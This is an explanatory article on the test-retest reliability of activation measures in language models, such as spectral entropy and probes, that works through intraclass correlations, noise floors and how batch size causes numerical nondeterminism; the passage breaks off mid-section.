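# Test-retest reliability of activation measures in language models: telling signal from run-to-run noise

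## Activations, spectral entropy and what counts as repeating a run

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same thing under the same conditions. Psychologists developed the idea for questionnaires and ability tests, where a score that swings widely from one week to the next is a poor measure of that person. Reliability also matters for measurements made inside language models. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, reduce them to one figure per text, and compare that figure between conditions, such as prompts that ask for honest answers and prompts that ask for deceptive ones. This comparison assumes that the figure would hardly change if they ran the same prompt twice.

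### From a prompt to a single number

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using only that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. An activation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces activations containing about 13 million numbers in total.

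To generate text, the model uses the last layer's vector for the most recent token to score every possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains two ways to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next one.

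Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score a by T before applying softmax, so token i has probability exp(aᵢ/T) / Σ exp(aⱼ/T). With three candidate tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so people write "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding.

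A run is one pass of one prompt through the model, with or without generated text, that yields one value of the measure. To reduce millions of numbers to one value, the researcher has to choose a layer, a set of tokens and a formula. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) recorded the activation at a single layer for every token the model generated, took the length (norm) of each vector, and summarized the resulting series with statistics such as its largest value and standard deviation. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) applied probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from activations, to the vector of one token at a time. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed one number per prompt and layer for how closely the distances between token vectors resemble distances along a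 tree. Their formula uses 2,000 randomly drawn groups of four tokens, so a different draw can change the result slightly even when the activations are identical.

### Spectral entropy

Spectral entropy summarises how widely a text's activations spread out. For a text of n tokens, the activations at one layer form a matrix X with one row per token. After the average row is subtracted from every row, XXᵀ/(n − 1) is the n-by-n token-by-token covariance matrix. Its entry for a pair of tokens is large when both tokens' activations differ from the average in the same direction.

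The eigenvalues of this matrix give the variance of the activations along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Many researchers compute them from the covariance between the vector's coordinates instead, but the choice makes no difference to the result: Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, note that the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can work with whichever is smaller. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Spectral entropy is the Shannon entropy of those shares:

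H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If three directions carry all the variance, with shares p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the terms −p ln p are 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. They sum to H = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Three equal shares would give ln 3 = 1.10, the maximum for three directions. If one direction carried all the variance, H would be 0. The exponential of H is a rough count of the directions in use, here e^0.80, or about 2.2.

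Suppose a second run of the same prompt gives shares of (0.69, 0.21, 0.10), so H rises to 0.81. If the second run had used a different prompt, a researcher might well have reported the 0.01-nat increase as an effect of the prompt.

*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) uses the same formula to follow models during training and gives its upper limit as ln D, where D is the number of coordinates in the vector. It pools all the tokens in a batch of texts, so its values describe the batch, not a single prompt. For a single text, the number of tokens usually sets a much lower limit. After centring, n tokens can spread along at most n − 1 directions, so H cannot exceed ln(n − 1), which is 2.94 for 20 tokens and 5.29 for 200.

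### What people mean by a repeat

Researchers use the word "repeat" for several different procedures, and a measure can look very stable under one and poor under another.

The narrowest way to repeat a run is to give the model exactly the same tokens again and generate nothing. In exact arithmetic the activations would be identical. Computers round, however, and the rounding can depend on the configuration, including how many other texts the machine processes in the same batch. This kind of repeat therefore exposes only numerical noise. If the machine, batch and number format all stay the same, software set to behave deterministically can return bit-for-bit identical activations, and that perfect agreement is nearly uninformative. To learn how much rounding matters, one has to vary something that ought not to affect the result, such as the batch size.

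Repeating a greedy generation can produce a different text, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. When two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different token. Up to the first swap, the two runs differ only by numerical noise. After it, they differ much more because the model is processing different words. Sampling produces the same kind of difference, so it makes sense to count these later differences as sampling noise. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns that a temperature of 0 does not remove the need for test-retest checks, partly because of rounding. For models behind a commercial interface, he also cites changes to the provider's infrastructure and silent updates to the model, and he considers the updates the greatest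 threat to reproducibility.

With sampled generation, the text usually differs from the start, so a repeat run shows sampling noise as well as numerical noise. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives an idea of how large this variation can be in outputs, though not in activations. Three fine-tuned models each marked 291 exam criteria five times with sampling switched on, and their exact repeatability was 49.8, 36.4 and 41.9 per cent. Greedy decoding would have removed the sampling variation, but numerical reproducibility would still have needed a separate check.

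Fixing the seed of the random number generator repeats the same draws, which makes a sampled run reproducible unless rounding differences change the result. It does not make the measure more reliable, because the value is still one draw from a spread of possible values, and the fixed seed hides that spread. Lin advises running the whole instrument in 5 to 100 independent sessions, depending on how variable the responses are, or continuing until the average is as precise as the study needs.

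Rewording the prompt tests what psychologists call parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between two versions of a test that should be equivalent. Lin distinguishes this from test-retest reliability, which holds the prompt and the parameters fixed. He cites work in which moral judgements by language models shifted dramatically when "Case 1" became "(A)". New wording changes the tokens and therefore the activations, so some change in an activation measure is inevitable, and none of it is noise in the computation. Whether the change is a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that spectral entropy rises when a prompt contains a moral dilemma, it should rise for more than one phrasing of the dilemma. Rewording matters little if the claim concerns one fixed prompt.

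Some stability checks repeat a measurement on fresh text. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) measured RankMe, a close relative of spectral entropy, on five different samples of web text of about 500,000 tokens each. The standard deviation across samples, averaged over layers, was 0.13 per cent of the mean for the language model Pythia-1.4B and 0.11 per cent for Mamba-1.4B. This suggests that RankMe is stable over half a million tokens, but it is very little evidence about one prompt of fifty tokens, where there is almost nothing to average over. No published study seems to have run the same prompts repeatedly and reported the retest reliability of their spectral entropy.

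Research on test-retest reliability is further along for what models write than for their activations. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), for example, administers its questionnaires five times per model and language, averages the correlation over all ten pairs of administrations, and also calculates an intraclass correlation, the usual index of reliability.

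### Re-encoding generated text

When two generated runs give different values, the texts may differ, the arithmetic may differ, or both. Re-encoding separates these causes. The researcher saves the generated text, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model over both in a single forward pass, without letting it choose any tokens. In other settings this is called teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as joining the question to an answer fixed in advance and doing one forward pass. The method works here because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In exact arithmetic, re-encoding would reproduce the activations from generation, so any gap between two passes over the same saved text is numerical noise.

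Suppose a prompt produces text A on one run and text B on another. Passing A through the model in two configurations shows how much rounding changes the measure. Passing A and B through the same configuration, ideally one in which repeated passes agree exactly, shows how much the different wording changes it. If the second difference is a hundred times the first, reducing rounding error will not help much, and the researcher needs more generations per prompt.

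Khatri's experiment shows how unequal the two parts can be. He ran the same probe on pairs of runs that used greedy decoding and differed only in configuration. At the twentieth generated token, the probe's verdict flipped in 0.15 per cent of cases where the runs' tokens had matched at the positions he checked, and in 12.9 per cent of cases where they had not. He advises anyone who probes generated text to re-encode it deterministically first, use decoding software whose results do not depend on the batch, or measure how often their probe's verdicts flip.

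Re-encoding cannot make two diverged texts match again, so a monitor that processes a model's answers as they are generated will still receive different answers under different configurations. Re-encoding also needs the exact tokens, because the software may split a saved string into different tokens when reprocessing it, and the activations will then differ for a reason unrelated to rounding. Khatri had not logged the tokens during his runs and had to reconstruct them from stored scores, which he had for only four positions in each text.

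### Reliability, noise floors and validity

The noise floor of a measure is how much it differs between runs when nothing of interest has changed. It is in the measure's own units (nats for spectral entropy), and each kind of repeat has its own noise floor. A study that compares sampled answers needs the noise floor for sampled answers, because the one from re-reading fixed prompts will be far too low.

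Reliability depends on how large the run-to-run noise is relative to the differences one hopes to detect. If the spectral entropies of a set of prompts range from 2 to 5 nats, run-to-run noise of 0.05 will leave the prompts in nearly the same order across repeated runs. If the entropies all lie between 3.00 and 3.05, the same noise will change their order considerably from run to run. A measure's reliability therefore depends on the prompts and model used to test it.

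A measure can be reliable without being valid. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies both concepts, which come from psychology, to measures of bias in language technology. Construct validity concerns what a tool measures and how that relates to what its users want to measure. One of the paper's examples is a widely used test for bias in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older systems assign to words. Because the vectors are fixed, recomputing the score with the same word lists gives the same answer, so retesting would not reveal any problem. Yet van der Wal and colleagues report that swapping in word lists of similar meaning can give contradictory results, and that the score does not seem to predict bias in the systems that use the embeddings.

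Something similar can happen with questionnaires for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), scale scores correlated at .965 or more between runs, so the scales captured very consistently how each model describes itself. But as the title indicates, there is a gap between those descriptions and how the models behave.

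Lin puts reliability first in his workflow, arguing that an unreliable instrument cannot be valid. That seems right as long as the instrument is clearly defined. If a single sampled run is too noisy to use but the average of fifty runs is steady, the instrument is the average.

The maximum spectral entropy rises with the number of tokens, which creates a validity problem that reruns cannot reveal. If one condition elicits longer answers than another, its spectral entropy will tend to be higher for that reason alone, and the difference will recur on every repeat. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) starts from the intuition that activations concentrate along a few directions when a response is coherent and scatter across many when it is uncertain. People may therefore take a high value as a sign of uncertainty when it reflects a longer answer.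 Dadfar had the same problem with the strength of slow oscillations in the activation norms, which grows with the length of the run, and so reported a per-token version alongside the raw one. Yang and colleagues excluded generated text from their main analysis so that differences in answer length could not be mistaken for differences in geometry.

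## Estimating reliability: one study worked through with numbers

To estimate a measure's reliability, a researcher runs several prompts several times each and compares how much the measure varies between prompts with how much it varies between runs of the same prompt. The study below is hypothetical, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

A researcher gives a model 20 prompts and samples five answers to each. She cuts every answer to 200 tokens so that length cannot affect the result, re-encodes all 100 texts in the same configuration and computes each text's spectral entropy at one layer. One prompt's five runs give 3.23, 2.99, 3.41, 3.17 and 3.20 nats, with an average of 3.20. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.09, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 0.0225 squared nats.

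### Separating the prompts from the noise

The simplest model of such data, the one-way random-effects model, treats each value as a sum of three parts:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Yᵢⱼ is the spectral entropy from run j of prompt i, and μ is the average over all prompts. The term aᵢ is prompt i's long-run average minus μ, and eᵢⱼ is the run's deviation from that long-run average. B is the variance of the a terms (between prompts), and W is the variance of the e terms (within a prompt). In the constructed study, B is 0.09 and W is 0.0225, so the standard deviation is 0.30 nats between prompts and 0.15 nats between runs of the same prompt.

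In a real study, the researcher doesn't know B and W and has to estimate them from two quantities called mean squares. The within-prompt mean square is the average of the 20 per-prompt variances, here 0.0225, and it estimates W directly.

For the between-prompt mean square, she averages each prompt's five runs, computes the variance of the 20 averages and multiplies it by 5. The averages differ partly because the prompts differ and partly because averaging five runs leaves some noise. Their variance is therefore B + W/5 = 0.09 + 0.0045 = 0.0945, and the mean square is 5 × 0.0945 = 0.4725. To recover B, she subtracts the noise variance W and divides by the number of runs: (0.4725 − 0.0225)/5 = 0.09. The constructed data reproduce the true variances exactly, whereas estimates from real data would scatter around them.

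### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between prompts:

ICC = B/(B + W) = 0.09/0.1125 = 0.80

It also equals the expected correlation, across prompts, between one run and another. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* also defines reliability as true-score variance over total variance, and points out that retesting assumes the true score has not changed between sessions. This assumption is safer for an open model with fixed weights than for a person, who gets tired, practises and grows older between sessions, but it can fail for a hosted model that its provider updates.

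If the researcher uses the average of five runs as her measure, the noise variance falls to W/5 and the reliability rises to 0.09/0.0945 = 0.95. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer without the variances. If one run has reliability R, the average of m runs has reliability mR/(1 + (m − 1)R).

Averaging can hide how unreliable single measurements are. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compares ratings of simulated counselling sessions. On one scale, a single expert's score had an ICC of 0.20, while the average of 15 experts had an ICC of 0.79. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result: 15 × 0.20/(1 + 14 × 0.20) = 0.79. But only 8 to 10 experts rated each transcript, and the paper warns that 0.79 does not describe the averages it used. For averages of 8 and 10 experts, the formula gives 0.67 and 0.71.

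The choice between the single-run and the averaged figure depends on how people will use the measure. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models rate 552 segments of call-centre conversations for qualities such as engagement, and ran each model four times on every segment. They report both figures because a system that adapts to a caller in real time gets one rating, whereas an analyst working afterwards can average several. Only 31 of their 213 metrics met their criteria. A monitor that reads a model's activations while the model is answering also gets one reading, so the single-run figure applies to it.

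Low reliability also weakens any correlation between the measure and something else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, which cannot correlate above √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with even a perfectly measured outcome. In the constructed study, where reliability is 0.80, the ceiling is √0.80 ≈ 0.89. If spectral entropy correlates 0.45 with a model's error rate, the correlation would have been about 0.50 without noise in the entropy.

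### The noise in nats

The standard error of measurement helps us judge how large a change in spectral entropy must be to stand out from run-to-run noise. The ICC can't be used for this because it has no units. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of repeated values on one prompt, or √W, which is 0.15 nats for single runs and 0.15/√5 = 0.067 nats for five-run averages.

Suppose the researcher runs a prompt once, changes something and runs it again. Both values contain noise, so their difference has a variance of 2W = 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.212. If the change had no effect, 95 per cent of such differences would lie within 1.96 × 0.212 = 0.42 nats of zero, so 0.42 nats is the minimal detectable change for single runs. If each value is instead an average of five runs, the minimal detectable change is 1.96 × √2 × 0.067 = 0.19 nats.

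The name is a little misleading, because a real change of exactly 0.42 nats would produce an observed difference above 0.42 only half the time. Noise is as likely to shrink the difference as to enlarge it. A real change would have to be about 0.59 nats for a comparison of single runs to detect it four times out of five. When nothing has changed, about one comparison in 20 will still exceed the threshold, so a researcher who compares two runs of each of her 20 prompts should expect one false alarm. The threshold applies to individual prompts, and an average over many prompts can reveal much smaller changes.

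*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives a real example with scores rather than activations. Two OpenAI models rated the same answers 50 times on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation within a question was about 0.60 points, and the paper concludes that one score has a margin of error of ±1.2 points. By the calculation above, two single scores would have to differ by about 1.7 points before noise became an unlikely explanation. The competing answers differed on average by 0.19 points according to one model and 0.36 according to the other.

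### How precisely 20 prompts determine the ICC

An ICC of 0.80 from 20 prompts is an estimate, and the usual way to put an interval around it starts from the ratio of the two mean squares, F = 0.4725/0.0225 = 21. The between-prompt mean square has 19 degrees of freedom (20 prompts minus one) and the within-prompt mean square has 80 (four for each prompt). The 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with 19 and 80 degrees of freedom is about 1.90, and with 80 and 19 it is about 2.24. Dividing 21 by the first gives 11.0, and multiplying it by the second gives 47.0. Each limit then goes into the formula (F − 1)/(F + k − 1), where k is the number of runs per prompt:

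lower limit: (11.0 − 1)/(11.0 + 4) = 0.67

upper limit: (47.0 − 1)/(47.0 + 4) = 0.90

So the data are consistent with either mediocre or excellent reliability, by many people's standards. The interval for the five-run averages is 0.91 to 0.98.

More runs per prompt would hardly narrow the interval. With ten runs per prompt and the same variances, it would be about 0.68 to 0.90. With 40 prompts and five runs each, the same total number of runs, it would be about 0.71 to 0.87. Most of the uncertainty comes from B, which the researcher estimates from only one average per prompt. Her estimate of the noise is much more precise because it has 80 degrees of freedom. The 95 per cent interval for the standard error of measurement is 0.13 to 0.18 nats.

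These intervals assume that the prompt averages and the noise are both normally distributed. If half the prompts were arithmetic problems and half were requests for poems, the averages would probably form two clusters. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts with replacement would then be a useful check on the intervals.

### The same noise with more similar prompts

Suppose the researcher repeats the study with 20 prompts that are much more alike, perhaps versions of one request with different names in them. The noise variance is still W = 0.0225, but the between-prompt variance is only 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The ICC falls to 0.0025/0.025 = 0.10, although the model, layer, formula and standard error of measurement are the same.

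| Runs averaged | Standard error of measurement (nats) | Minimal detectable change (nats) | ICC, varied prompts | ICC, similar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

With the similar prompts, averaging 36 runs gives the same reliability as one run with the varied prompts. The interval for the single-run ICC of 0.10 extends from −0.04 to 0.33. A share of variance cannot be negative, but its estimate can be when the between-prompt mean square is smaller than the within-prompt one. A few of Krzemińska and colleagues' metrics have estimates just below zero, which are best read as no detectable difference between segments.

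A measure that always returns the same number has no noise, but its ICC is undefined because both variances are zero. Krzemińska and colleagues excluded any metric for which one category made up at least 99 per cent of the ratings.

The same effect can make comparisons between models misleading. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran eight systems 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-5 with web search was the most accurate, at 77 per cent, but had the lowest ICC, 0.50, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o with search. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the low ICC as GPT-5 being the least stable.

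The reported figures imply within-question variances of about 0.089 for GPT-5 and 0.063 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was noisier. But its between-question variance was 0.088, half of GPT-4o's 0.174, as one would expect when a system gets most questions right. With GPT-4o's between-question variance, GPT-5's noise would have given an ICC of about 0.66, so roughly two thirds of the gap between their ICCs comes from GPT-5's smaller spread between questions. Yagubyan's ICCs, 0.58 and 0.77 for his two judges, are probably lowered in the same way, since he deliberately chose answers of similar quality and the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

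Two measures taken from the same texts can differ just as much in reliability. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten differently worded prompts and 100 samples of each combination. They added terms to the variance model for the language model and for how particular models respond to particular prompts. Prompt wording accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in originality and 4 per cent in the number of ideas, while repeated sampling accounted for 11 and 34 per cent respectively. Adding the share for model-specific responses to the share for prompts gives a reliability, for differences between prompts within one model, of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. A single sample per prompt would therefore rank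 the ten prompts fairly well on originality but poorly on the number of ideas.

### Robust effects, unreliable individuals

Psychologists have found this problem in some of their most dependable experiments. In the Stroop task, people respond to the colour of a word and take longer when the word names a different colour. Nearly everyone shows the effect. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested students on the Stroop task and six other well-established tasks in two sessions three weeks apart. The tasks' reliabilities ranged from 0 to .82, and most were low. *The reliability paradox* attributes the low values to small differences between people rather than to especially noisy measurements.

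Hedge and colleagues point out that "reliable" has two meanings. Experimenters call an effect reliable when it replicates, and they want everyone to respond alike because variation between people makes the average less certain. Researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable when it ranks people consistently, which requires people to differ. Variance between people is in the numerator of the ICC and in the denominator of the t statistic.

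Activation measures can behave in the same way. Suppose that, in the constructed study, an instruction to answer deceptively raises spectral entropy by 0.20 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts. The researcher runs each prompt once with the instruction and once without, and subtracts. The noise variance of each difference is 0.045 and the true variance between prompts is 0.0025, so the ICC of the differences is 0.0025/0.0475 = 0.05. Yet the average difference over the 20 prompts has a standard error of √(0.0475/20) = 0.049, about a quarter of the effect. She can be fairly sure that the instruction raises entropy on average, but she has learned almost nothing about which prompts it affects most.

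Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, is a close precedent because its users also reduce a huge number of readings to one figure and compare it between conditions. Elliott and colleagues (2020) pooled studies that had scanned people more than once during a task and found an average ICC of 0.397 across 90 studies, according to *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*, which classes anything below 0.4 as poor. An earlier meta-analysis of 13 studies, cited in *The YOUth cohort study*, found an average of 0.50 with a range of 0.16 to 0.88.

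No simple design flaw seems to explain the low average. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* notes that in Elliott and colleagues' analysis the type of task, its length and the time between scans made no significant difference to reliability. In the paper's own study, people judged themselves and others in two sessions a year apart. Brain activity in the separate conditions had good reliability in some areas, but the difference between judging oneself and judging other people had poor reliability, because subtracting one condition from the other removes much of what is stable about a person and leaves the noise of both.

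fMRI can still show that a task activates a region. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* notes that robust effects within people do not necessarily yield reliable scores for comparing people. Repeated measurements are much easier to collect from language models, because rerunning a prompt hundreds of times costs very little, whereas a person can spend only so many hours in a scanner.

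However, averaging may not be the best use of those reruns. *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* argues that averaging over trials before the analysis can greatly weaken estimates of effect sizes and correlations. It recommends hierarchical models, which keep every trial and estimate the noise and the true differences together. A hierarchical model of Hedge and colleagues' data supported the view that Stroop effects and flanker effects (slower responses to an arrow when the symbols around it point the other way) are uncorrelated. Unreliable averages could not have shown whether the effects were uncorrelated or whether noise was hiding a real correlation.

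### Choosing a form of the ICC

Everything so far uses ICC(1,1). In this notation, from Shrout and Fleiss (1979), the first number identifies the variance model, and the second is 1 for a single measurement or k for an average of k measurements. The right model depends on whether the repeats have anything in common across prompts.

ICC(1,1) suits the constructed study because the study's runs are interchangeable. The third run of one prompt has no connection with the third run of another, so shuffling the run numbers within each prompt would change nothing.

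If the researcher instead runs all 20 prompts in one session and all 20 again after a software update, each session may have its own effect on every prompt, which a two-way model estimates separately. ICC(2,1) treats the two sessions as a sample of the sessions in which people might use the measure, and counts differences between sessions as error. ICC(3,1) treats these two sessions as the only ones of interest and, in its usual version, ignores constant differences between them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of interpretability scores, makes a similar distinction, using ICC(1,1) for random draws of examples and a two-way form for a fixed set of conditions.

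Suppose the update raises every prompt's spectral entropy by 0.30 nats, with variances as before and one run per prompt in each session. The forms then disagree considerably:

| Statistic | What happens to a constant shift | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICC(1,1) | Counts as run-to-run noise | 0.50 |
| ICC(2,1) | Counts as error, estimated separately | 0.57 |
| ICC(3,1) | Ignored | 0.80 |
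| Pearson correlation | Ignored | 0.80 |

The 0.80 estimate is far too high for comparing values from before and after the update, but it is right for comparing prompts within one session.

Papers do not always make clear which form of the ICC they used. Krzemińska and colleagues call theirs ICC(3,1), but their formula uses the within-segment mean square, which makes it the one-way form. For four interchangeable reruns, the one-way form is the better choice. Yagubyan uses ICC(2,1) for repeated calls to the same judge, which gives nearly the same result as the one-way form as long as scores do not shift systematically between the first call and the fiftieth.

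### Shifts that a correlation cannot show

Many retest studies report only a Pearson correlation between two sessions. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) does this for GPT models' ratings of metaphors. All the correlations were above 0.90 through the API, but they ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini in the ChatGPT web interface. The lower values show that the ratings varied between sessions, but even a high correlation does not show that they stayed the same.

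The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, which can have any positive slope. The correlation would not change if every rating in the second session were a full point higher, and it would be 1 if the second session's values were exactly half the first session's. Krzemińska and colleagues rejected pairwise correlations partly because they can be high despite systematic shifts between repeats.

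A Bland-Altman plot shows such shifts. For each prompt, the researcher plots the difference between the two values against their average. She then draws a line at the mean difference and two more, called the limits of agreement, at 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. About 95 per cent of the differences should fall between these limits.

In the example with the software update, the mean difference is 0.30 nats and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.212, so the limits of agreement are −0.12 and 0.72. With 20 prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the mean difference is about 0.20 to 0.40, which excludes zero. Without a shift, the limits would have been ±0.42. This matches the minimal detectable change because both are calculated from the spread of differences between two single runs.

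The plot can also show that the noise varies between prompts, which can't be seen from the ICC or a single standard error of measurement. Suppose that ten of the 20 prompts have a noise standard deviation of 0.05 nats and the other ten, which invite more open-ended answers, have one of 0.206. The average noise variance is still 0.0225 and the overall minimal detectable change is still 0.42, but the correct figure is 0.14 for the first ten prompts and 0.57 for the others. If the open-ended prompts also have higher entropy, the points on the plot will fan out towards the right. The researcher could then report separate figures for the two groups, or check whether taking logarithms evens out the noise.

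### How many runs are enough

Several recent studies cover how many repeats a language model needs before an estimate becomes stable, but they all concern what models write or the scores they give, not activations.

Mustahsan and colleagues examined how the ICC changes with the number of runs. Besides FRAMES, they used GAIA, a set of questions for AI agents that often require tools and many steps, again with 64 runs per question. On the easiest level, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.648 with two runs, 0.587 with eight, 0.574 with 16 and 0.561 with all 64. They conclude that the ICC settles after about 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest, where GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.428 to 0.304.

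Most of this decline seems to come from the formula. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the question averages as the between-question variance, without subtracting the noise left in those averages, which is W divided by the number of runs. In the constructed study with five runs, this mistake would raise the reliability estimate only from 0.80 to 0.81. With the similar prompts and only two runs, it would raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.38.

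The subtraction lowers the two-run figure for GPT-4o on the easiest level from 0.648 to 0.57, very close to the value from 64 runs. For GPT-5 on the hardest level, it lowers the figure from 0.686 to 0.63, which matches the 64-run estimate. GPT-4o on the hardest level is an exception, because its corrected estimate rises from about 0.20 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. That level has only 26 questions and GPT-4o got 6.6 per cent of answers right, so a few lucky answers could move the result. On the other levels, a standard estimator would probably have settled with far fewer than 8 to 16 runs.

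Other recommended run counts answer different questions. Yagubyan's 11 runs are what a judge needs for its majority verdict between two answers to match the verdict from 50 runs 95 per cent of the time. Even 50 runs were too few for the questions on which the judge's verdicts varied most. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) uses 50 runs per image, a number chosen after running one image 5,000 times and measuring how the spread of the average shrank. The spread fell in proportion to 1/√N, as theory predicts, so it keeps shrinking even where the curve looks flat. It is better to start from the precision one needs. In the constructed study, estimating a prompt's average spectral entropy to within ±0.05 nats would take (1.96 × 0.15/0.05)² ≈ 35 runs.

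However many runs there are, each has to be computed anew, because a cache that returns a stored answer makes the measure look perfectly reliable. Lin advises researchers to take account of caching by providers, and Krzemińska and colleagues switched off caching in the software they used to call the models.

For a reliability study of an activation measure, the best split between prompts and runs depends on the answer itself. With n prompts and k runs each, the standard error of an estimated ICC of R is approximately

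√[2(1 − R)²(1 + (k − 1)R)² / (k(k − 1)(n − 1))]

With 100 runs in total and a true ICC of 0.80, the standard error of the estimated ICC is 0.051 for 50 prompts with two runs each and 0.061 for 20 prompts with five runs each. If the true ICC is 0.10, the 20-prompt design is more precise, with a standard error of 0.09 compared with 0.14 for the 50-prompt design. A small pilot, perhaps ten prompts with five runs each, is usually enough to show whether the ICC is closer to 0.80 or 0.10.

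## Why the same prompt gives different numbers: the batch-size case

In the constructed study, the researcher re-encoded all 100 texts in one configuration, so differences in rounding added nothing to the noise. Researchers rarely use a measure in only one configuration. A colleague may repeat the analysis on another graphics processor (GPU), or a server may process a prompt alone at night and alongside thirty others at noon. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why changes like these can alter a model's output even at temperature 0.

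### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits, so they usually have to round after an addition. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), which means computer addition is non-associative. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, rounding removes the 0.1, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the answer is 0.1. In a longer example, 10,000 random orderings of eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

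Models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so the order of addition can matter for numbers of ordinary size too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 in bfloat16 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 to one of them first, rounding removes both small numbers and the total stays at 1. In float32, which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same answer.

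### Why exact repeats agree

Each number in an activation comes from sums of thousands of products, so adding them in a different order can change its last digits. People often attribute such changes to the GPU's parallelism, arguing that its cores add their parts in whatever order they finish.

Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some GPU operations behave this way, but notes that a language model doesn't need them to process text. The operations it does need combine their partial sums in a fixed order, regardless of core timing. To demonstrate this, the company multiplied the same two random matrices 1,000 times on a GPU in bfloat16, and every result was bit-for-bit identical to the first.

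Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found the same with entire models in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. They trained 180 small text classifiers, and repeating a text in an identical setting reproduced the scores bit for bit on every combination of hardware and software they tried. Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences they observed to the scheduling of parallel threads. But they compared different configurations, so their data fit either explanation. The exact repeats would be hard to explain if unpredictable thread timing caused the differences.

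### What a different batch size changes

A GPU runs a separate program, or kernel, for each type of operation. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With only one or two texts, that would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial sums. For example, it might compute a sum of 100 numbers as five sums of 20. Splitting a sum this way doesn't change its exact total, but it can change how the computed result is rounded.

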